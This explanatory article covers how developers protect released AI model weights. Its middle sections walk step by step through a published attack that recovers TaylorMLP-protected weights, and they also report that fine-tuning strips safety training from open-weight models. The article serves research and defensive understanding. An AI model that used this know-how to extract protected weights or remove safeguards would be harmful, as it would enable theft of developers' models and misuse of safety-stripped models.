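# Why protected AI model releases are hard to hedge, and what can be changed after a protection scheme is broken

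## What is a model protection scheme, and what does it mean that schemes are exclusive?

A model protection scheme is a technical method for limiting what the holder of a released AI model can do with it or learn from it. Developers use them when they want customers or the public to run a model on their own machines without getting unrestricted use of everything in it. The methods include encrypted files and isolated processors, and some only help a developer recognise a stolen copy.

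Developers mainly want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to a prompt. Running a model, which researchers call inference, means using the weights to compute an output from an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model as often as they like, pass on copies, and change its behaviour by training it further on new data (fine-tuning). Weights are also expensive to produce. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of over $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4.

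Developers have usually offered models either through an API (application programming interface) or as open weights, and *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a dilemma. With an API, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests over the network. The developer keeps control of the weights, but a hospital that wants summaries of patient records has to send those records to another company, and it loses the service whenever that company's servers go down. With open weights, the hospital downloads the model and the records never leave the building. The developer then has little say in what happens to the model and cannot take it back, though halting downloads can still slow its spread, as the UK AI Security Institute points out in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

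NVIDIA describes the same trade-off in a 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' premises. In its comparison, an API protects the provider's intellectual property, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing, a hardware approach that NVIDIA's own chips support, protects both. NVIDIA is describing its own product, and the claim is true only while the hardware remains secure, but protecting both is a fair description of what most protection schemes aim to do.

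### The five algorithms of a weight release scheme

A weight release scheme is a protection scheme that turns a model's original weights into a released version that users can run but should not be able to turn back into the originals. Yang and colleagues define it as five algorithms because they wanted work in this field to follow cryptographers, who begin by writing down exactly which parts a system has.

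By analogy, a bakery that wants people to make its cake at home without learning the recipe could sell a ready-made mix.

| Algorithm | In symbols | What it does | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | W ← Train(D) | Learns the weights W from a dataset D | The bakers work out a recipe through years of trials |
| Run | y ← Run(W, x) | Computes an output y from an input x with the original weights | Staff bake from the recipe in their own kitchen |
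| KGen | (sk, pk) ← KGen() | Generates a private key sk for the developer and a public key pk for users | The bakers draw up a secret blending chart and a matching card for customers |
| Release | W′ ← Release(sk, W) | Turns the original weights W into the released version W′ | Staff follow the chart to blend the mix |
| Run′ | y′ ← Run′(pk, W′, x) | Computes an output y′ from the released version | A customer bakes from the mix with the help of the card |

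The arrows mean that the same call can give slightly different results by chance. KGen may do nothing, because many schemes need no key. Yang and colleagues call a scheme correct if y′ always matches y to within a small tolerance.

They then define security as a game. An attacker receives the public key and the released version, and produces a guess W* at the original weights. If W* is close enough to W, the attacker has achieved weight recovery. The scheme is secure against weight recovery if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. Yang and colleagues regard this as a weak requirement, since an attacker can do damage without recovering everything, so they add two stricter ones. The first requires that the attacker cannot get the same outputs with less computation than Run′ uses, which matters when a developer has deliberately slowed down the free version. The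 second requires that an attacker who sees two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, cannot tell which of them a released version came from.

The attacker in this game gets everything an honest customer gets, including pk. If a developer encrypts the weights and gives each customer the decryption key, every customer can recover W, so the scheme fails. Encryption can protect the weights from customers only if a separate component, such as a chip or a remote server that can withhold a key, prevents them from getting either the key or the decrypted weights. The five algorithms don't represent such a component separately, so the definition fits some kinds of protection much better than others.

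### Five families of protection

The closest fit is the mathematical transformation of weights. The developer replaces the original numbers with others that produce the same or nearly the same outputs, and relies on the originals being hard to recover. The opponent is the user, who has the whole released version to study. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) introduced one such scheme, TaylorMLP, and claimed that nobody could reconstruct the weights from the released numbers, but Yang and colleagues later did. TaylorMLP has no key, so its only secret is the original weights. Other designs keep a secret outside the released numbers. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) splits a model between a trusted and an untrusted party and gives a security proof, though the basic protocol assumes that the untrusted party follows the rules while trying to learn what it can. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based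 On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied schemes that shuffle, rescale or mask the weights before an ordinary graphics processor works on them, while a small protected area of the device holds the secret needed to correct the results. They found a weakness shared by several published schemes and used it to build substitute models that performed comparably to the protected ones.

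A more familiar scheme is to encrypt the weights with a standard cipher and control who gets the key. Someone who copies the file without the key gets nothing usable. The secret is the decryption key, so the protection is only as good as the arrangements for guarding it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents an encrypted file format, explicitly assumes a trustworthy key broker, a service that releases a decryption key only when stated conditions are met, and leaves the protection of that service out of scope. Encryption alone also does not protect weights while they are decrypted in the memory of a customer's machine.

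Trusted hardware is meant to close that gap. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that should keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes the industry definition of confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside such an environment. The developer ships encrypted weights, and the customer's hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software it is running. A key broker checks the attestation and releases the decryption key into protected memory. The opponent is whoever controls the machine, and NVIDIA calls theft by the infrastructure owner the biggest risk for model providers. The approach depends on the model's decryption key and on signing keys tied to the hardware, without which an attestation would prove nothing, so an attacker who obtains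 either through the chip defeats it.

Safeguards trained into the weights are meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, or lack dangerous knowledge, even after a hostile user has fine-tuned it. They don't rely on secrecy, since the attacker has the full weights and can change them at will. Results so far are poor. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with special defences. For every model, at least one attack pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. The UK AI Security Institute is more hopeful about removing harmful material before training. In its research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times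 better than defences added afterwards.

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner show that a suspect model is a copy or descendant of theirs, but they do not stop anyone from using the model. Liu and colleagues define a watermark as a signal that the owner deliberately embeds and later checks with a key, and a fingerprint as a trait the model already has, which the owner compares with the same trait in the suspect. (Some researchers call planted signals fingerprints too.) The opponent is someone who redistributes the model or passes it off as their own. As an example of unauthorised redistribution, Liu and colleagues cite the 2024 leak of a model known as Miqu on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A watermark's secret is its key or, in one common design that *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes, a set of trigger queries to which the model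 gives prearranged answers. A fingerprint in the strict sense needs no planted secret, but its evidence is probabilistic, and heavy fine-tuning or merging with another model can weaken it.

### What is on the market and what is only on paper

Companies already sell or ship products that use encrypted files and trusted hardware. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains how developers can encrypt a built-in model by adding one compiler flag. The key goes to Apple's server, and the app downloads it at first launch, as Pastuszak (2026) explains in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. Apps depend on that server to load their models. In July 2025, a developer reported in the Apple forum thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that encrypted models in a working app had suddenly stopped loading because the server no longer found the key. Unity, the game engine company, documents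 a similar option for models shipped inside games. Zhu and colleagues also list Intel's OpenVINO, Microsoft's Windows ML and CoreWeave's Tensorizer as industry tools with encryption, while their own CryptoTensors is a proof of concept.

The most prominent release on trusted hardware is Google's Gemini, which became generally available for customers' own data centres in August 2025. SC Media, in *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, named the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters. In April 2026 Sambi, in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, announced a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models on newer NVIDIA chips for customers with a network link to Google, alongside existing support for fully disconnected sites. Google keeps considerable control over the connected version. According to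 Google Cloud's documentation, the customer must buy a server of one exact certified configuration, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which are isolated by hardware from the rest of the server and shut down if the server loses contact with Google's attestation service for more than 30 minutes. The speech company ElevenLabs is a second example, though the evidence for it is weaker. In a testimonial on the website of its partner Fortanix, which supplies the key management, an ElevenLabs engineer says that the arrangement lets government, healthcare and finance organisations run its models on their own servers.

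The other families are further from commercial use. Ordinary safety training is standard in some commercial open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama family, but the versions built to survive tampering come mostly from research groups. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering harmful content out of training data, but have published little about how well it works. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to using watermarks in weights is getting model-sharing platforms to build in the checks. Mathematical transformation has so far appeared only in papers.

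In both commercial families, someone other than the customer controls a key, and in Google's connected version the customer's copy needs continuing contact with the developer. TaylorMLP has neither feature, and it is the scheme Yang and colleagues were considering when they called such schemes exclusive.

### The exclusivity remark

The remark comes near the end of their paper, under "Clear security goals" in a list of design principles for future schemes. They write that current weight release schemes are "usually exclusive", meaning that two of them are "generally not easily combined to hedge the risk". In their one example, if a developer has released a model in TaylorMLP's format and somebody breaks TaylorMLP, the developer may not easily switch to another scheme, so the released model is under threat.

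Yang and colleagues write nothing more on this point. Their experiments test whether weights can be recovered from TaylorMLP; they did not try to combine any two schemes or survey past releases. The remark is best read as the judgement of people who had just broken one scheme and thought about what its users could do next. They hedge it throughout ("usually", "generally", "may not easily") and apply it to weight release schemes, a narrower class than the five families. They discuss watermarks and fingerprints under a separate heading, although their definition of a weight release scheme allows for a hidden watermark.

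It also runs together three claims that could be true or false independently.

One claim is that it is hard to stack schemes, which means applying two to the same copy so that an attacker has to break both. Whether this is true depends on technical compatibility. The second scheme has to accept the first one's output, and the customer still has to be able to run the result at a tolerable speed.

Another claim, about insurance, is that a second scheme does little to reduce the developer's loss if the first one breaks. This does not follow from the difficulty of stacking schemes, because a developer could also spread the risk by releasing some copies under one scheme and some under another. The claim could also hold even if stacking succeeds, because one attack may defeat both schemes if they share the weakness that Zhou and colleagues found in several published designs.

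After a scheme is broken, a developer can still publish a new version of the model under a better one, so the last claim, that a model released under a broken scheme cannot be moved to a new one, is too strong if taken literally. The difficulty is with the copies already released. A customer who has a TaylorMLP file needs nothing more from the developer to run it, and neither does an attacker who wants to take it apart. Google's connected servers, by contrast, stop when they lose contact with the attestation service.

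## How does TaylorMLP hide weights, and how were they recovered?

Researchers at Rice University and four other American universities designed TaylorMLP as a kind of trial version. *Taylor Unswift* describes a user who downloads a deliberately slow copy of a model, tests it on private data, and asks the developer for the original weights if the results are good. The developer can then insist on a contract. The slow copy therefore has to give the same answers as the original, and nobody should be able to turn it back into the fast one. TaylorMLP's answers closely matched the original's, but seven months after the paper appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, Yang and colleagues showed that the slow copy could be turned back into the fast model.

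### Turning a layer into a list of coefficients

Most large language models are stacks of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes the numbers for each word separately. TaylorMLP changes only the MLP layers.

An MLP layer first multiplies its input x by a weight matrix V, which gives a list of numbers z = Vx. It adds a fixed offset b, called the bias, and passes each result through an activation function, a simple curve that lets the network learn more than straight-line relationships. Finally it takes weighted sums of the results, using a second matrix W, and adds another offset c. In symbols, output number i is

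y_i = W_i · Act(z + b) + c_i

where W_i is row i of W and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Each entry of z + b belongs to one unit of the layer. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original paper, a layer has 14,336 units and 4,096 outputs, so W has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. TaylorMLP is meant to hide W, b and c. V stays in the released file unchanged.

The disguise is a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth curve near a chosen point from the curve's height, slope and higher derivatives at that point. The developer picks an expansion point z₀ for each unit, halfway between the highest and lowest values that z reaches on a large collection of text. Near that point,

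Act(z + b) ≈ the sum, for n from 0 to N, of Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n! × (z − z₀)ⁿ

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and N is the number of the last term. The developer then multiplies W into every term and publishes only the products:

Θₙ = W × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n!

Θ₀ also includes c. The released file contains V, z₀ and the coefficients Θ₀ to Θ_N, but not W, b or c. A user computes the layer's output by multiplying each Θₙ by (z − z₀)ⁿ and adding the results.

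For example, suppose a single unit uses the activation function SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and that W is 2, z₀ + b is 0.5, and c is zero. When z is 0.5 above z₀, the original layer computes 2 × SiLU(1), or about 1.462. Summing the first few terms of the series with the released coefficients gives a value close to that.

| n | nth derivative of SiLU at 0.5 | Released Θₙ | Term when z − z₀ = 0.5 | Running total |
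|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 1.480 | 0.740 | 1.362 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.441 | 0.110 | 1.473 |
| 3 | −0.221 | −0.074 | −0.009 | 1.464 |

The same sum makes the released layer slow. At N = 8, nine coefficients replace each protected weight in W, so the layer does nine multiplications for every one in an ordinary layer. The extra coefficients also make the file larger.

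### What TaylorMLP's designers claimed

On Llama-3-8B, the scheme slowed generation about tenfold at N = 8 without hurting accuracy. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and accuracy here is the average over four question-answering tests.)

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Seconds per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 0.440 |
| N = 0 | 0.036 | 0.207 |
| N = 2 | 0.068 | 0.434 |
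| N = 4 | 0.134 | 0.440 |
| N = 6 | 0.228 | 0.441 |
| N = 8 | 0.324 | 0.441 |

At N = 8 the slowdown was 8.7 times for a second model, Mistral-7B, and 3.9 times for the smaller Phi-2.

TaylorMLP protected 1.31 billion of the roughly 8 billion parameters in Llama-3-8B and left the rest unchanged in the released file. The protected parameters were 10,000 of the 14,336 columns of W in each of 32 layers. The designers chose the units whose z values varied least and protected as many as they could without losing accuracy. They had a mathematical reason to be selective. For SiLU, the series converges only within a limited distance of the expansion point (at least π, and more if z₀ + b is far from zero), so adding terms can't correct the output of a unit whose z varies too widely. The paper states that the series converges to the right answer for every z as N grows, which is true for GELU, another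 common activation function, but not for SiLU.

*Taylor Unswift* claims that recovering the weights is infeasible but doesn't prove it. It also claims a defence against LoRA, a low-compute fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the existing weights, on the grounds that LoRA needs the original weights.

Even before anyone recovered a weight, users could avoid some of the slowdown. Θ₀ to Θ₄ are the same whether the developer publishes five coefficients or nine, so a user with the N = 8 file can leave out the last four terms. For Llama-3-8B, this gives the speed of the N = 4 version with no loss in average accuracy. Stopping at N = 2 would be faster still, but in one of the paper's examples the model then repeated the questions before answering them.

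### Cancelling the weight

The developer has to publish more than one coefficient per weight, because the model is useless with only one, as the accuracy at N = 0 shows. Each additional coefficient gives an attacker another equation with the same two unknowns, W and b. With a single coefficient, the claim that recovery is infeasible would have been reasonable, because an attacker who sees Θ₁ = 1.480 can't tell whether it is 2 × 0.740 or 4 × 0.370.

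Yang and colleagues use two of these equations to get rid of W. Multiplying Θₙ by n! leaves W × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b). Doing the same with a different coefficient, Θₘ, and dividing one by the other gives

(m! Θₘ)/(n! Θₙ) = Act⁽ᵐ⁾(z₀ + b)/Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)

Everything on the left is in the released file. The only unknown on the right is z₀ + b, which a computer can find with Newton's method, a standard way of improving a guess until it solves an equation. Subtracting z₀ gives b, and dividing n! Θₙ by Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) gives W. Starting from Θ₁ is safest because Θ₀ also contains c. Once W and b are known, c follows from Θ₀.

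For the unit in the example, the attacker reads Θ₁ = 1.480 and Θ₂ = 0.441 from the file and computes Θ₁/(2Θ₂), which is about 1.68. The attacker then finds the point where the first derivative of SiLU is 1.68 times the second, which is 0.5. The first derivative there is 0.740, so the weight is 1.480/0.740 = 2.

The same ratio also occurs near −3.84, where the weight would have to be about −25.6. The next coefficient rules out this solution, because those values would make Θ₃ about +0.043, but the file contains −0.074. An attacker with nine coefficients can make plenty of checks like this.

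An attacker also has far fewer unknowns to find than there are protected weights. The multiplier Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n! depends on the unit but not on the output, so it is the same for all 4,096 weights in a column, and each Θₙ is just W with its columns rescaled. Rescaling leaves the direction of every column exposed, as Zhou and colleagues point out about other schemes that do this. The attacker can see how the weights in a column compare with one another and lacks only their common scale. In Llama-3-8B, recovering the 1.31 billion protected weights requires finding at most 320,000 unknown biases, one for each protected unit.

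There may not even be that many. According to Hugging Face's *LLaMA* documentation, by default models of this type use SiLU and have no biases in their MLP layers. If b is zero, z₀ + b equals z₀, which the developer has published, so the attacker can skip the ratio and divide Θ₁ by the first derivative of SiLU at z₀. TaylorMLP therefore hides nothing in a Llama model with the default settings. Yang and colleagues solve the harder, general case and don't mention this shortcut.

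### The recovery experiment

Yang and colleagues tested their attack on four sizes of Meta's OPT model, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They applied TaylorMLP to each model themselves and ran the attack on a machine with a 20-core processor, 128 GB of memory and no graphics card. They counted a weight as recovered if the result was within 1 percent of the original.

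The attack recovered between 99.76 and 100 percent of the protected weights, with both Llama-2 models at 100 percent. Recovery took 20 seconds for the smallest model and 571 seconds for the largest, Llama-2-13B. At cloud prices for a comparable machine, the most expensive recovery cost $0.22. The worst result was for OPT-1.3B, where the attack missed about a million of 403 million weights. Most of the failures were due to rounding. Ratios of higher derivatives fluctuate wildly at some points away from zero, so small errors in the stored numbers become large errors in the recovered weights.

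The original paper tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 rather than these models. I doubt this matters much for the result, because the algebra depends on the activation function, not the particular model.

 Llama-2-7B is the closest match, with 1.44 billion protected weights against 1.31 billion in Llama-3-8B.

The OPT results are harder to interpret. According to *OPT* (2022), all the OPT models use ReLU, an activation function that is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. Its second and higher derivatives are zero everywhere except at an input of zero, where they don't exist. A Taylor series therefore can't represent ReLU on both sides of zero, and the attack would have no nonzero second derivative to divide by. Yang and colleagues don't say which activation function they used for OPT. They may have substituted SiLU or GELU, which their appendix analyses. If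 so, the OPT figures show that the algebra works on realistic weights, but not that it works on a release anyone could have used. The Llama-2 figures don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues did not run the recovered models to compare their answers with the originals, but since every Llama-2 weight was recovered to within 1 percent, a large difference would be surprising.

### Three security games

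Yang and colleagues define each of their three security requirements for a weight release scheme as a game in which the attacker receives the released version W′ and the public key pk. For TaylorMLP, pk is empty.

| Game | What else the attacker receives | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | Nothing | Returns weights close enough to the original W |
| Efficient inference | An input x | Returns the released model's output for x, within a tolerance, using less computation than the released model |
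| Indistinguishability | Two different sets of original weights, W₀ and W₁, trained on the same data | Works out which of the two the developer turned into W′ |

A scheme counts as secure only if an attacker's advantage is negligible. In the first two games, the advantage is the probability of winning. In the third, random guessing wins half the time, so the advantage is 2 × |probability of winning − ½|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

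Weight recovery is the hardest game for the attacker, so a scheme that fails it should also fail the others. Yang and colleagues prove this by reduction, which means using a successful attack on one game to build an attack on another. In the indistinguishability game, the attacker recovers the weights from W′ and answers W₀ if they match W₀, or W₁ if they don't. In the efficient inference game, the attacker recovers the weights and runs the ordinary model on x. The output is right because a correct scheme gives the same outputs as the original model.

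That second attack also has to be cheap, and here the proof needs an assumption:

Cost(Run′) ≫ Cost(Run) + Cost(recovery)

Running the released model once must take much longer than recovering the weights and running the original model combined. Whether this is true of TaylorMLP depends on how much text the user wants. In the original paper's timings for Llama-3-8B at N = 8, each token takes 0.324 seconds with the released weights and 0.031 seconds with the originals, so recovery saves 0.293 seconds per token. Recovering Llama-2-7B took 319 seconds, which at that rate would be made up after about 1,100 tokens, or a page or two of text. The 571 seconds for Llama-2-13B would take about 1,950 tokens to make up. If the user had already dropped the last four terms, recovery would save only 0.103 seconds per token, and making up the 319 seconds would take about 3,100 tokens.

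These estimates are rough because the timings come from different models and hardware. The TaylorMLP paper measured generation on NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, and Yang and colleagues measured recovery on a desktop processor. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a regular user would reach it quickly, and one person could recover the weights and share them with everyone else.

The estimate does show a gap in the formal argument. Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP fails the efficient inference game because it fails weight recovery. But the attacker in that game gets only one input, and recovering the weights to produce one short answer takes far more computation than it saves. The conclusion holds if the output is long, or if the attacker can use the recovered weights on many inputs, as any real attacker would.

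The indistinguishability game seems too easy for the attacker. Someone who holds W₀, W₁ and W′ can run all three on the same input. If the scheme is correct, W′ gives the same output as the weights it came from. Two models from separate training runs will usually disagree on some input, so the attacker can tell which weights W′ came from without learning anything about how the scheme hides them. Unless the definition limits the attacker to less computation than a few runs of the model, or requires W₀ and W₁ to behave identically, no useful scheme could satisfy it. TaylorMLP's failure in this game is therefore weak evidence against it, and its failure in the weight recovery game is more serious.

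### Why the original tests missed the flaw

TaylorMLP's designers tested whether unauthorised users could reconstruct the protected weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers and tried to learn the right values by further training.

In the first test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Phi-2 on the four question-answering datasets. Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 0.461 to 0.078, and Phi-2's from 0.388 to 0.098. In the second test, they distilled Llama-3-8B, training a model to imitate its outputs using about 35,600 samples of web text. The distilled model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was over 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. When asked to fill in missing words in a passage, the distilled model repeatedly produced "addCriterion".

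In both tests, the simulated attacker discarded the coefficients Θ, which contain the protected weights in a form that is easy to reverse, and tried to relearn up to 1.31 billion numbers from a modest amount of data. The results would have been just as reassuring if the developer had published W itself alongside the model, because the attacker would not have looked at it. The tests measured how hard it is to replace missing weights. That is a fair question when a developer withholds part of a model, but TaylorMLP gives its user everything needed to compute the layer.

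The tests were also poor evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B scored 0.12 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while guessing would score about 0.25.

### Repairs and later schemes

TaylorMLP's designers do not appear to have published a reply or a repaired version. Adding more secret numbers, for instance by rescaling each unit by a random amount, probably wouldn't help for long. At N = 8, the file supplies eight equations for each weight even without Θ₀, and every weight in a column shares the same secrets.

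A repair would also have to deal with a more general problem, which *SLIP-SEC* uses to explain why a naive version of its own protocol is insecure. Whoever runs a layer can see its inputs and outputs. Each input and output pair gives a linear equation in the layer's weights, and with enough pairs an attacker can solve for all of them. The same reasoning applies to TaylorMLP. In a model without biases, a user who knows z can compute Act(z) directly, so the only unknowns in y = W · Act(z) + c are the weights and the offset. Around 10,000 suitable inputs would be enough to recover the protected columns of a Llama-3-8B layer, up to the accuracy of the approximation, however the developer had disguised the coefficients.

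SLIP avoids this by keeping the true inputs away from the machine that does most of the computation. Its trusted party adds random numbers to the layer's input before sending it out, then removes their effect from the result. SLIP's proof is much stronger than anything in the TaylorMLP paper, but the trusted party has to take part every time the model runs, so users can't download the model and run it offline.

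Other recent schemes also rely on a trusted component, and most make more modest claims. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a model together with its LoRA add-ons and assumes that trusted hardware guards the restoration keys. It aims for practical resistance to known methods of extracting weights and explicitly does not promise that recovery is cryptographically impossible. ArrowCloak, however, came with an argument that it was hard to break. It is one of the schemes Zhou and colleagues examined when they found the weakness they shared. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) identifies gaps in that argument and presents an attack that reconstructs the weights from their disguised version and the public model the developer started from. Zhou and colleagues have proposed a stronger family of disguises, but tested it only against their own existing attack and do not claim it is secure in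 general.

TaylorMLP promised what cryptographers call obfuscation, which means turning a program into a form that anyone can run but nobody can inspect. Researchers have made great theoretical progress on obfuscation, but it is nowhere near practical for a language model. *SLIP-SEC* cites an estimate for a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Obfuscating it takes 23.5 minutes, and the result takes 11.6 GB to store and 77 seconds for each run.

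## Why can two protection schemes not simply be applied to the same model?

An attack run on a desktop computer broke TaylorMLP in minutes, so a developer might want to add a second scheme to the same copy to force an attacker to break both. Two schemes that transform weights usually can't be combined, because the second can't process what the first produces. Some pairs are compatible but make the model too slow to be useful. Protections added by training avoid both problems, but adding one can erase another.

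### The second scheme has no weights to work on

To stack two schemes, in the notation of Yang and colleagues, a developer would have to compute

W″ = Release₂(sk₂, Release₁(sk₁, W))

This only makes sense if Release₂ accepts the format that Release₁ produces, which is generally not the format of ordinary weights.

TaylorMLP replaces an activation function with a polynomial, so a second application has no activation function left to approximate. Expanding the polynomial around a new point gives another polynomial of the same degree with the same outputs. At best, this adds one more secret number per unit, which probably wouldn't delay an attacker for long.

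Other transformations have similar problems. Schemes that shuffle, rescale or mask weights are designed for ordinary matrices. Yang and colleagues mention a design that builds the network into a locked circuit, which works only in a specific configuration. A TaylorMLP layer would presumably need a different circuit.

Stacking two schemes is still possible in principle. Someone could design a masking scheme for TaylorMLP's coefficients, for example. But five schemes form 20 ordered pairs, and someone would have to design a combination for each one separately and then work out whether it was secure.

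A developer could also use each scheme on a different part of the model. TaylorMLP leaves the attention layers unchanged, so a second scheme could protect those. An attacker would then have to break both schemes to recover every weight, but each part would still have only one scheme protecting it, so breaking TaylorMLP alone would expose all the weights it covers.

Watermarks are easier to combine with a transformation. Yang and colleagues give hidden watermarking as a case where W′ has the same format as W, so a developer can add the watermark first and then transform the weights. A watermark that the owner checks by sending trigger queries should survive the transformation, because a correct scheme preserves the model's outputs. The watermark doesn't make the weights harder to recover, but it may help the owner recognise a recovered copy.

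File encryption is the most flexible exception because a cipher works on any data. An encrypted format such as CryptoTensors stores tensors, which are arrays of numbers, so it can store TaylorMLP's coefficients and return them exactly on decryption. The developer has to compute the coefficients before encrypting, because encrypted weights look like random numbers.

A thief who copies the encrypted file has to get the key and then break TaylorMLP, but a customer whose machine decrypts the file to run the model only has to break TaylorMLP.

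The developer could make customers face both obstacles by allowing decryption only inside a trusted execution environment. An attacker would then have to extract the coefficients from the hardware and reverse them. This would combine the two schemes, but the hardware would provide nearly all the protection, because TaylorMLP would add only minutes to the work of anyone able to break the hardware.

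### Slowdowns multiply

If one scheme makes a computation four times slower and another makes the result three times slower, the customer waits twelve times as long. The timings for Llama-3-8B in *Taylor Unswift* provide a more realistic example. The slowdown at N = 8 is deliberate, so N = 4 is the fairer setting, being the lowest tested that kept the model's average accuracy. The table adds a hypothetical second scheme that slows the whole computation by the same factor as the first.

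| Protection | Slowdown | Seconds per token | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.031 | 16 seconds |
| TaylorMLP, N = 4 | 4.3 | 0.134 | 67 seconds |
| TaylorMLP, N = 4, and an equally slow scheme | 18.7 | 0.58 | 4.8 minutes |
| TaylorMLP, N = 8 | 10.5 | 0.324 | 2.7 minutes |
| TaylorMLP, N = 8, and an equally slow scheme | 109 | 3.4 | 28 minutes |

Some second schemes would be much slower than this. Cryptographers have built protocols that run a model without revealing either the weights or the user's input, but Yang and colleagues describe their overhead as "orders of magnitude". If that means at least a factor of 100, adding one to TaylorMLP at N = 4 would lengthen the wait for the 500-token answer to nearly two hours.

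Storage can multiply in the same way. At N = 4, TaylorMLP stores five coefficients per protected weight. A second scheme that replaced each coefficient with five numbers would need 25 numbers per protected weight, or about 33 billion for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 8 billion in the entire original model.

The slowdowns multiply only when both schemes act on the same computation. If they cover different layers, the delays add up instead. TaylorMLP at N = 4 adds 0.103 seconds per token. A second scheme that doubled the time spent on the attention layers would add at most another 0.031 seconds, which is the time the whole original model takes per token. The total would be at most about 5.3 times the original, compared with 8.6 times if the second scheme doubled everything. File encryption adds even less delay, because the machine decrypts the file once, when it loads the model, rather than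 for every token.

Stacking two schemes also prevents customers from using standard software. Yang and colleagues recommend that Run′ work with mainstream inference frameworks, the programs people normally use to run models. They warn that special execution environments and unusual file formats put customers off, however secure the scheme is. Two stacked transformations would need software written for that pair, and someone would have to maintain it as frameworks and model designs changed.

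### Training can undo earlier protection

When a developer adds a watermark or a safeguard by training, the result is still an ordinary set of weights, and the model usually runs at the same speed and in the same software. But every protection added this way depends on the same weights, so training in a second one changes the weights that the first depends on.

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) tested this on small image classifiers. They trained over 1,000 models, with ten runs for each pair of mechanisms, on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles).

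They paired three ways of proving ownership with two ways of training a safer model. The first ownership method, a backdoor watermark, teaches the model prearranged answers to 100 out-of-place images, which for CIFAR10 were pictures of traffic signs. The second, radioactive data, is a set of training images with imperceptible changes that leave a detectable trace in any model trained on them. The third, dataset inference, is a fingerprint that tests whether a suspect model treats the owner's training data as a stolen copy would.

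One of the safer training methods was differentially private training, which limits any single training example's influence by capping its effect and adding noise. The other was adversarial training, which trains the model on images altered to fool it, so that similar images won't fool it later.

In the table, each cell gives the result for one mechanism alone, followed by the result for the pair.

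| Pair | Measure | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and private training | Watermark accuracy | 0.97 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.12 |
| Watermark and adversarial training | Accuracy on altered images | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.82 → 0.65 |
| Radioactive data and private training | Radioactive signal | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.11 | 0.202 → 0.19 |
| Radioactive data and adversarial training | Radioactive signal | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |

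Private training ruined the watermark because the watermark relies on the model memorising odd images, which private training is designed to prevent. The model's accuracy on those images was 0.12, close to guessing among ten possible answers. Radioactive data survived private training, although with a weaker signal. Szyller and Asokan attribute its survival to many altered images pushing the model in the same direction, so the trace doesn't depend on any one of them.

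Adversarial training removed the radioactive signal, which came from changes similar to those the training teaches a model to ignore. It left the watermark intact, but the watermarked models were easier to fool on two of the three datasets.

Dataset inference worked alongside both training methods, but it can produce false positives. When the researchers split CIFAR10 in half and trained one model on each half, the test identified the second model as stolen from the first with high confidence, even though the two shared no training images. A developer who chose dataset inference for its compatibility could therefore accuse an innocent competitor.

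The CIFAR10 result for private training is less informative than the MNIST result, because private training alone had already reduced the CIFAR10 model's ordinary accuracy from 92 to 38 percent. Few people would have wanted to release that model, with or without a watermark. On MNIST, the private model was still 98 percent accurate before the watermark was added.

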